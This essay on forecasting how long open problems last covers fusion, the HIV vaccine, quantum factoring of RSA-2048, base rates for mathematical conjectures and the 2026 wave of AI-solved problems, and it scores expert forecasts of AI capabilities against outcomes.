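Early fusion researchers could still misread their results. In January 1958 Harwell announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine holding hot deuterium, was producing neutrons. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. Basil Rose, a Harwell physicist, then found that neutrons leaving in one direction along the ring had more energy than those leaving in the other. Nuclei in a hot gas move equally in all directions, so they should produce no such difference. Electric fields in the unstable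 gas had accelerated a small share of the nuclei to high speeds, and their collisions produced the neutrons. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Counting neutrons had been a poor substitute for measuring the quantities in Lawson's criterion.

### Why fusion forecasts failed

Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, researchers raised the triple product roughly ten thousandfold, doubling it about every two and a quarter years, mainly in ring-shaped magnetic machines called tokamaks. The Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about half of the required figure in the 1990s. Extrapolating the trend would have put the full figure about two years away, but no tokamak beat the record for more than two decades. Better results needed a much larger machine or much stronger magnets. ITER, the international tokamak meant to take the next step, is still under construction in France. Its schedule, revised in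 2024, puts the start of research in 2034 and the use of deuterium and tritium in 2039. The trend was a correct measure of progress toward the target, but it depended on governments continuing to build bigger machines.

Lack of money explains part of fusion's delay. In 1976 American officials published five possible fusion programmes. The most ambitious would have led to a demonstration power plant by about 1990. The cheapest, which kept spending at its existing level, would never have led to one, and from the later 1980s actual spending fell below even that level. A 1980 law aimed for a demonstration plant by 2000, but Congress never provided the money. Because the optimistic dates depended on effort that didn't happen, missing them is weaker evidence that fusion is hard than it appears. It is still some evidence, because the planners also assumed that larger machines would behave as expected.

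Laser fusion shows that a shortage of money can't explain every delay. The National Ignition Facility in California, which cost about $3.5 billion and compresses a fuel capsule with 192 laser beams, started operating in 2009. Its managers aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, but the facility didn't do so until 5 December 2022, when the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, more than the 2.05 megajoules that the lasers had delivered to the target.

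| National Ignition Facility | Energy released (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Best result to 2018 | about 0.05 |
| February 2021 | 0.17 |
| August 2021 | 1.35 |
| December 2022 | 3.15 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 |

Until 2021 the fusion output was less than a tenth of the laser energy, and it then rose eightfold in six months. Once the fuel passes the ignition threshold, where it heats itself faster than it cools, a small improvement in the capsule or the laser pulse brings a large gain in energy. In 2020 the programme was years late and, judged by output alone, nowhere near its goal, but a forecaster who knew how steep the threshold was had reason to expect that success, if it came, would be abrupt.

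Ignition did not make fusion a source of power. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver the 2.05 megajoules in 2022, and a power plant would need to fire many times a second instead of a few times a week. Private investors had put nearly $10 billion into fusion companies by the middle of 2025. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, then expected its first tokamak to start up in 2027 and its first power station to open in the early 2030s. As of 5 December 2026, four years after ignition, one kind of machine has met the scientific requirement, but nobody has built a power plant around it.

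A careful forecaster in 1955 should have noticed that a fusion machine had to meet Lawson's condition before engineers could begin on the rest of a power station, including its heat-resistant walls and tritium supply. Bhabha's twenty-year forecast left no time for any of these steps to take longer than planned. When there was still no power station by 1975, forecasters who had recognized this sequence should have lowered their estimates of fusion's chances only modestly, while those who had shared Bhabha's confidence should have lowered theirs much more.

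### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She added, "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in approximately two years." Many retellings omit "for testing" and turn this into a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. Her forecast for testing was only about a year off. The French scientist Daniel Zagury injected himself and a few volunteers in Zaire with an experimental vaccine in 1986, and the first American trial began in 1987. The mistake was to think that a vaccine ready for testing was close to one that worked.

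Hope for an HIV vaccine was reasonable in the mid-1980s. A measles vaccine had gone on sale nine years after researchers first isolated the virus, and a vaccine against a cat virus related to HIV went on sale in 1985. But the polio vaccine had come 47 years after the virus was identified, and malaria still had no vaccine, although its parasite had been known for a century. In 1984, a forecaster using the measles, polio and malaria cases would have given a median wait of perhaps fifteen or twenty years, with some chance of a much longer one.

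Researchers identified most of the biological obstacles later. HIV makes frequent errors when it copies its genes, so one patient can carry many variants and a vaccine must cover far more. Sugars hide most of its surface protein from antibodies. The virus infects the immune cells that organise a response, and it inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived cells, where the immune system can't detect them. A vaccine may therefore have to stop infection almost completely, whereas many vaccines work by limiting an infection that the body then clears.

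Some warning signs were visible in 1984. Scientists knew that viruses of this family insert themselves into their host's DNA. The blood test that Heckler announced along with her vaccine forecast detected antibodies in people who still carried the virus, so making antibodies had not cleared their infection. Measles patients nearly always recover and are then immune, so a measles vaccine only has to imitate what the body already does. There was no comparable group of people who had recovered from HIV, and a careful forecaster could have treated this as a sign of a missing mechanism. Nobody could have been certain at the time, because doctors had followed few patients for long.

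The trials gave disappointing answers slowly.

| Trial | Year of result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX, two trials | 2003 | No protection |
| Step | 2007 | Stopped early; more infections in some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 505 | 2013 | Stopped early, no protection |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2020 | Stopped early, no protection |
| Imbokodo | 2021 | 25% fewer infections, within the range of chance |
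| Mosaico | 2023 | Stopped early, no protection |
| PrEPVacc | 2023 | Stopped early |

The only positive result for an HIV vaccine came from a trial of 16,402 volunteers in Thailand, where 51 people in the vaccinated group and 74 in the placebo group caught HIV. If the vaccine had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. A South African trial of a similar vaccine, adapted to the local strain, recorded 129 infections in the vaccinated group and 123 in the placebo group. Together, the two results give little reason to think that this kind of vaccine protects people well.

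A few infected people eventually make antibodies that block many strains, but only after years of the virus and the immune system adapting to each other. Researchers now aim to guide the body through those stages with a series of different injections. In a trial published in 2022, the first injection produced the desired starting cells in 35 of 36 people. The later stages remain unproven, and no HIV vaccine is on the market.

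Researchers have made more progress in preventing HIV infection with a drug than with a vaccine. Lenacapavir blocks the virus and is injected twice a year. In an African trial in 2024, none of the more than 2,100 young women who received it became infected, and American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025. It protects people only while they keep taking it. Even so, a 1984 forecast of "an injection that prevents HIV" would have come true after 41 years, whereas a forecast of a vaccine would still not have.

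### What separated the quick cases from the slow ones

Once the missing piece had been named, solving it took nine years for flight, counting from Chanute's list, and nine for the reactor, counting from Szilard's idea. Fusion took 67 years from Lawson's report to reach ignition in a laboratory, and there is still no fusion power station. The HIV vaccine is still missing after 42 years. Four things that forecasters could have checked in advance might explain the difference.

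| | Flight | Fission reactor | Fusion power | HIV vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one informative test | A glide lasting seconds | Days with small equipment | A new machine taking years | Thousands of volunteers over years |
| Mechanism known at the start | Largely | No, until 1938 | Yes | No |
| Numerical target | For the engine, not for balance | Yes, after 1939 | Yes | No |
| Effort | A few amateurs and Langley | Small, then enormous | Large, but below plan | Large |

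Only the cost of a test matches the speed of development in all four cases. A numerical target doesn't distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones, because fusion had the clearest target and took longest. Knowing the mechanism doesn't either, since the physics of fusion was settled decades before the reactor, while the physics of fission was unknown until four years before its reactor. The evidence on spending is mixed. The Wrights used their own earnings and beat a $73,000 project, but work on fission became quick only when governments spent heavily.

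A plausible reason is how long each test takes. The Wrights could run a test in an afternoon, so a wrong assumption about their wings set them back only a few weeks, but a project whose tests each take a decade can lose a decade to one wrong assumption. Quicker substitutes help only if they predict the real result. The vaccine in the Step trial had done well in some monkey experiments but failed in people, and ZETA's neutrons turned out not to come from thermonuclear fusion. Quick tests also don't guarantee success. Alchemists could test their recipes for gold in an afternoon and never succeeded, because no chemical recipe exists. Fermi's group split uranium in 1934 but mistook the products for new elements.

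Four cases can barely support even this much. Suppose two of the four share a feature that has nothing to do with speed. There are six ways to choose two cases out of four, so the chance that those two are the quick ones is one in six. Someone who checks four such unrelated features has a 52% chance (1 − (5/6)⁴) of finding at least one that matches the two quick cases exactly.

The strength of this evidence therefore depends on whether the forecaster chose the feature before looking at the cases. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that cheap tests speed up a technology and, if they do, a 50% chance that all four cases would fit the pattern. If the forecaster chose the feature in advance, a perfect fit has a likelihood ratio of 3 (a half against the sixth expected by chance), which raises the probability that cheap tests help to 75%. If the forecaster tried four features and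 kept the one that fitted, the ratio is about 1.4, and the probability rises only to 58%.

The choice of cases weakens the evidence further. People remember flight and fission because famous experts were wrong about them shortly before they succeeded, and fusion and the HIV vaccine because hopeful forecasts failed for so long. These four cases can show that forecasts are sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic, but not how often either error happens.

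## Estimating how long an open problem will last

Four famous cases are too few to show how long unsolved problems usually last. Forecasters can make better estimates by measuring how far today's machines fall short of a known requirement, or by collecting many similar problems and recording how long each one took to solve.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

Engineers know fairly precisely what a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. RSA-2048 is secure as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a 617-digit number, which would take far too long with the best published methods for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers, but nobody has yet built one large and accurate enough to run it on numbers of that size.

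Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many unreliable physical ones. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined a machine's number of physical qubits, N, and its error rate, p, into one score. The score estimates how many logical qubits the machine could support:

L = N / (4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)².

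Here 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate Sevilla and Riedel allowed a logical qubit, and 0.01 is the physical error rate above which adding more qubits doesn't help. At a physical error rate of 0.001, the first logarithm (in base 10) is 15.5 and the second is 1, so each logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical ones. They assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take 4,100 logical qubits.

| Error rate per operation | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 |
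|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47,000 | 190 million |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

The score can be a fraction, so it can be used for machines that can't yet support one logical qubit. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.3%, which gives a score of about 0.007.

Sevilla and Riedel fitted exponential trends to the qubit counts and error rates of existing machines and extended them. They estimated a less than 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039, and a less than 5% chance that anyone would reach a score of 1, their threshold for a proof of concept, before 2026. They meant these figures as an upper limit on the likely pace of progress, because they used the best reported numbers and assumed that exponential growth would continue. Other experts expected faster progress. In a survey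 that Sevilla and Riedel cite, half of the respondents thought it likely or highly likely that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2035.

Their method was pessimistic in one respect, though, because it held the requirement at 4,100 logical qubits while other researchers were finding ways to manage with fewer. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1%. Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut that estimate at least twentyfold under the same hardware assumptions.

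| | 2019 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | about 6,200 | 1,399 |
| Toffoli gates (a basic operation) | about 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Running time | 8 hours | under a week |

The newer method needs fewer than a quarter as many logical qubits and uses fewer physical qubits for each one. In return, it does more operations and takes longer, so the smaller machine has to run accurately for days.

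Better hardware and better algorithms can therefore both close the gap. Suppose a company has 1,000 sufficiently accurate qubits and doubles the number every two years. It would reach 20 million in about 29 years and one million in about 20, so algorithms that cut the requirement from 20 million to one million save nearly nine years. If the requirement also keeps halving every four years, the company would have enough qubits in about 13 years. Forecasters should be cautious about assuming that the halving will continue, since each reduction depends on a new idea, and nobody knows how many more there are.

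Extrapolating a trend to a threshold works only when scientists already know what threshold would be enough. Even then, the trend can stop, as it did in fusion when governments stopped building larger machines. The threshold also applies to only one route. If a mathematician found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, RSA-2048 could be broken without a large quantum computer.

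### How long conjectures stay open

Most unsolved problems have no such threshold, and mathematical conjectures usually have no score. Forecasters can still look at how long past conjectures lasted. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts took conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

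Many conjectures are still open, and leaving them out makes the wait look too short. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an open conjecture as a survivor up to its present age and then drops it from the calculation. Suppose mathematicians solved one of five conjectures after 10 years and another after 50, and the other three are still open at ages 30, 80 and 100. Four of the five lasted more than 10 years. The conjecture that is still open at age 30 then drops out, which leaves three at age 50, and two of those lasted longer. The estimated chance of lasting more than 50 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, although the two solved conjectures took only 30 years on average.

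AI Impacts found that the share of problems still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. At that 117-year half-life, an open problem has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used a Wikipedia list. It had 144 conjectures, 60 resolved and 84 open, and a resolution rate of 1% a year fitted best. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years. The half-life, which is the figure to compare with AI Impacts' estimate, is 69 years. It is shorter because a few very long waits pull up the average.

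Hisano and Sornette concluded that they could not say anything meaningful about how quickly conjectures are solved, because the number of mathematicians had changed too much and the data were too limited. The number of conjectures proposed each year had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, so most of those on the list were recent and had had little time to be solved. Several other curves also fitted the data about as well as the exponential one.

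Even so, Hisano and Sornette offered a forecast for P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. *New Scientist* had published an estimate of a roughly 50% chance that somebody would settle it by 2024, based on 18 problems that had all been solved. Hisano and Sornette lowered this to 41%. They said that the figure allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance each year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the question was first posed. By 2012 the question had been open for 41 of those years. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11%.

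### Which cases get into the sample

Wikipedia's list is a biased sample of conjectures. Few people remember conjectures proved within five years, and Hisano and Sornette suspected that their data left out many that had lasted between a few years and a few decades. Bergal adds that especially hard conjectures may be more famous, and that people may forget old ones that nobody solved. Leaving out quickly solved conjectures makes the typical wait look too long, while leaving out forgotten unsolved ones makes it look too short. A forecaster who wants the rate for a famous problem should worry more about the second error, because famous problems are the ones that people have tried and failed to solve.

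A catalogue of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how much difficulty varies within one list. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that its curator, Thomas Bloom, changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years before. Bloom hoped that clearing up the obscure problems would leave a core of difficult ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom then chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. A forecaster who applied the catalogue's recent success rate to those 68 would have expected many more.

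Records of engineering projects have the opposite bias, because they tend to overrepresent successes. A cancelled project has no completion date, so it does not appear in any table of how late projects finished.

Tables of past delays are still useful when they account for how mature each technology was at the start. NASA rates technologies on a readiness scale from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principle, to 9, when the technology has worked on a real mission. Dubos, Saleh and Braun's *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (2008) compared these ratings with delays in past space programmes and found that programmes starting with less mature technology ran later on average. If immature projects overran by 80%, say, and mature ones by 20%, a five-year plan would take nine years with immature technology and six with mature technology. A single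 average for all projects would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

These figures suit problems that engineers already know how to attack. A spacecraft programme has a schedule because somebody believes the remaining steps will work. An HIV vaccine or a proof of a conjecture has no such schedule against which to measure an overrun, so the forecaster has to go back to looking at how long similar problems have lasted.

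### The solutions of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the base rate for mathematics became an unreliable guide to how long an open problem would last. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). In August, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems using computing that would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's usual prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

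On 6 October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so it had given its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching.

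One result in the October batch dealt with the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a function closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers can equal zero. All the undecided zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis says they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver at the edges, which got thinner further up. OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the whole hypothesis. Forty-five days later, on 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and a team of Claude models proved the whole hypothesis. The October result had given forecasters good reason to expect a proof much sooner than the base rate implied.

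djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and the six-month total was higher than the total for 1992 to 2025. Those 34 years therefore averaged fewer than one solution a year, which agrees well with Hisano and Sornette's 1%. The base rate had been accurate for a generation.

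A forecaster who assumed a hazard rate of 1% a year would have expected about one of the hundred problems to be solved each year. Instead, 32 were solved in six months, which is equivalent to a hazard rate of 54% a year. Luck can't explain the difference, because even if the old record of four a year had been the normal rate, the chance of 32 or more in six months would have been less than one in 10²⁶.

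### Why the old rate failed

A yearly rate rests on an unstated assumption about how many people are trying to solve the problem and how good they are. With one serious attempt a year and a 1% chance of success, the yearly rate is 1%. With 50 such attempts, it is 39%, and if each attempt is also twice as likely to succeed, it is 64%. AI changed both the number of attempts and their chance of success. A specialist may need years to learn the background to one conjecture, while OpenAI set one model to work on thousands of problems across most of mathematics.

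These figures overstate the gain if the attempts resemble one another. Fifty runs of the same model will probably share its blind spots, just as research groups that don't publish their failures repeat one another's. But the growth in attempts explains why a rate from the 20th century was of so little use in forecasting 2026. Counting researcher-years or computing instead of calendar years, as Davidson suggests, would have given a closer forecast, because it ties the forecast to the amount of effort.

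Critics of the *New Scientist* estimate objected in 2011 that a base rate is reliable only while the conditions behind it hold, and Hisano and Sornette agreed. They had in mind slow growth in the number of mathematicians, which takes 55 years to triple at 2% a year, but the rate of solving the top 100 problems rose about 75-fold in a few months.

A forecaster could have allowed for this without predicting it. Suppose that, early in 2026, a forecaster gave a 95% chance that the rate for famous conjectures would stay at 1% a year and a 5% chance that AI would raise it to 50%. The average forecast for the next year would have been 3.5%, with most of it coming from the unlikely case. A small probability of a change in conditions can therefore matter more than the base rate. The forecaster could also have updated quickly. Five solutions in one month among a hundred problems would be about five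 million times more probable at the higher rate than at the lower one, so one such month would have settled which rate applied.

The new rate may not last either. At that rate, about half of the remaining 68 problems would be solved within eleven months. The 32 solved so far were presumably the ones best suited to current models, so the remaining problems are harder for AI on average. However, models have been improving within months, and a newer model may solve a problem that an older one could not in August.

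The change may be smaller outside mathematics. Bergal suggested that the time taken to solve conjectures might help forecasters estimate how long theoretical problems in AI will last, to the extent that the two are alike. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a program can check many proofs automatically. A vaccine trial still takes years, however many ideas AI produces for it. Theorems can also take time to find practical uses. In October, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expected that some would come once people understood the ideas. The wave is a good reason to forecast earlier solutions to problems that can be solved by thinking and checked easily, but a weaker reason to forecast an earlier fusion power station.

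### P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP). The problem was still open on 3 December 2026, although AI had by then solved several related problems.

The closest of these is Valiant's hypothesis, also called VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P versus NP from 1979. Claude proved it in November, in a 70-page paper described in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. Valiant's hypothesis was always the easier target, because a strong form of P ≠ NP implies it, given a standard assumption in number theory. The October batch also included a result on unique games, a conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, describes that result as adjacent to P versus NP but not about it.

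Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another theoretical computer scientist, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by his old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

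Solutions to related problems should raise the odds that P versus NP will be solved soon, to the extent that those problems would have stayed open if P versus NP were still far from solved. Suppose a forecaster, before November, gave P versus NP a 10% chance of being solved within five years, and thinks that if a solution is that close, Valiant's hypothesis had a 90% chance of being settled by now.

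| Chance that Valiant's hypothesis would have fallen by now even if P versus NP is far off | Forecast for P versus NP after the proof |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 11% |

Someone who thinks like Aaronson would choose a figure near the top of the table, and someone who thinks like Fortnow one near the bottom. In six months, AI solved about a third of the hundred most-discussed problems, many of them unrelated to P versus NP, so it had a fair chance of solving an easier problem related to P versus NP anyway. That rules out the top row and supports something like the middle one, in which the forecast doubles.

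The difficulty these problems share gives Aaronson's view some support, because techniques that worked on one question about the limits of computation may work on the next. Fortnow's remark that he sees no good approach is also weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020. Amnon Shashua, an Israeli computer scientist, told Globes that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used on Valiant's hypothesis. If he is right, experts' failure to see a way forward is a poor guide to whether a model will find one.

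Researchers have evidence beyond intuition that P versus NP is hard. Since the 1970s, they have proved three theorems showing that broad families of proof techniques cannot settle it. Nobody had proved equally strong obstacles for Valiant's hypothesis. A new method could avoid all three obstacles, as AlphaGo avoided the need for handwritten rules for scoring Go positions, but a forecaster should still give P versus NP a lower chance of being solved than an average problem on the list.

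Results on related problems can also make the answer to an open problem less certain. *Another AI Breakthrough*, a blog post by twyman that relays an AI-written explanation, reports that an AI found an unexpectedly fast method for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The post says that Ryan Williams of MIT now wants computer scientists to give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP. If the post describes his view accurately, that view would raise the chance of a surprise without making a proof in either direction much closer.

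The next few years will help to decide between Aaronson's and Fortnow's views. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that P versus NP is the kind of problem AI now solves at the 2026 rate of 54% a year, and an 80% chance that the old rate of 1% a year still applies. The forecast chance of a solution in the next year is then about 12%. If the problem is still open at the end of 2028, the 20% should fall to about 5%, and the chance of a solution in the following year to just under 4%.

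## Capabilities said to be missing from AI, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 and early 2020, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. Fifteen worked in computer science, and the others included philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists. She asked what deep learning could not do, and whether it could lead to a system that matched average adults on the mental abilities needed for paid work. She did not ask for dates, because survey medians show that experts disagree but not why. The experts disagreed about what AI lacked, and some of their claims were specific enough to check now.

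Her study, published in 2021, lists 40 limitations. Everyone she interviewed thought deep learning was useful. Optimists thought more computing power, more data and steady small improvements might be enough. One thought training networks on the code programmers share on GitHub could lead to superintelligence. Pessimists thought essential ideas were missing. One suspected that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", because most of the tasks people care about are poorly defined and lack large sets of labelled examples.

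### Cremer's five disputed areas

Cremer found that both sides kept appealing to the same five open questions, and the evidence from 2026 bears on all of them.

She called one of these abstraction, meaning whether networks form general concepts. Her list included the complaint that networks could not properly build or parse sentences by the rules of grammar. Language models could do both within a few years. The evidence on harder concepts comes from mathematics. *AI #196*, a weekly news post, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Deleting unnecessary steps would hardly shorten a proof that much, so Claude probably found general statements that each replaced many special cases.

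Generalisation is a network's ability to handle cases unlike those it trained on. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) says that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. The model had no existing solution to copy. Models generalise much better than they did in 2020, but they still fail systematically on particular versions of easy visual questions. Pessimists also complained that networks need a disproportionate amount of extra data for each new skill. AI companies got around this by collecting enormous amounts of data, and never taught networks to learn from as few examples as a child does.

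Experts also disagreed about whether a network needs a compact model of cause and effect, and whether it could learn one. Cremer asked some of them why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. AI systems now write whole papers, but choosing which experiments to run is a better test. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this on problems with checkable answers. Judging by AI systems' output, the limitation has shrunk a lot, but nobody has settled whether the networks contain a compact causal model.

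Planning was the fourth area. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The longest tasks that the best public model could complete with 80% reliability were about 15 minutes long in March 2025, and a model reached three hours in April 2026. But these are mostly tasks that a program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from autumn 2026, argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter task lengths, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied. Long-term planning has improved greatly, but forecasters cannot treat it as solved.

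The last of the five areas, and the one that has changed least, is whether a system has to learn by acting in the world and seeing what happens. Companies now train AI agents by trial and error in software, where mistakes do little harm. After release, a model's network normally stays fixed, even as the model acts in the world.

Nobody has graded all 40 limitations, and a pessimist could pick harder examples than these. Cremer warned that several might turn out to be one problem under different names. Later progress supports her, since larger networks, more data and more trial-and-error training improved grammar, mathematics and planning together, with no separate breakthrough for each. A forecaster who treated the 40 as independent, and gave each a generous 90% chance of being solved by the end of 2026, would have put the chance of solving them all at 1.5%. That forecast has not failed,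 since some of the limitations remain. But AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so the remaining limitations were not prerequisites for doing that.

By 2025 the disagreement had shifted to timing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed another 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

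### How the forecasts turned out

Few experts expected the results in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one 21 months after the survey. Assuming a constant yearly chance, a median of 2054 implied about a 4% chance of success that soon.

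In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel an easier question, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the panel disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of its members at 81% or above and another quarter at 30% or below. Todd gave 7% by December 2027 because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having new insights. He had no measurement of that gap, and it turned out to be small.

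His review also scores forecasts of several more ordinary measures, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
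| METR's task length at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, made the least accurate forecasts, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd says that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The five misses are related, because underestimating how fast models were improving in 2025 and 2026 would have caused most of them.

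Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described very fast progress, and in August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's other errors were political. The Chinese government has not merged its country's AI projects, the leading American companies have weaker security than the scenario assumed, and public interest in AI did not grow as predicted.

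Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were mostly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one clear exception, a cybersecurity test called Cybench on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters ignored the existing trend, explaining that the test looked very hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. The trend already reflected how quickly AI systems come to solve hard questions, so adjusting for the test's apparent difficulty made the forecast worse.

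When AI overcomes a predicted barrier, people can also deny that they ever thought it mattered. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize Problems. He complains that some of them now name a new test each time AI passes the old one. A new test is sometimes fair, as it was after Deep Blue showed that chess needed less general intelligence than people had supposed. But someone who said in 2006 that AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem would change their mind, and whose forecast has not changed, should explain what they have since learned about the problem that makes its solution weaker evidence than they thought.

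### Turning missing capabilities into months

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a probability for each missing step and multiplied them. In *Timelines Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) instead estimated how long each missing capability would take and added the times. They were forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

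The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. It estimates when an AI would match the best human score, and a curve fitted to past scores suggested 2026. It then lists what such an AI would still lack. Each item adds one difficulty to the one before, so the estimates do not count the same work twice. The model measures each gap in months of progress at the pace of 2024. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the same gaps.

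| Gap | Lifland's median, in months | FutureSearch's median, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large bodies of code | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learning the special skills of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
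| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Total of the medians | 42.5 | 74.6 |

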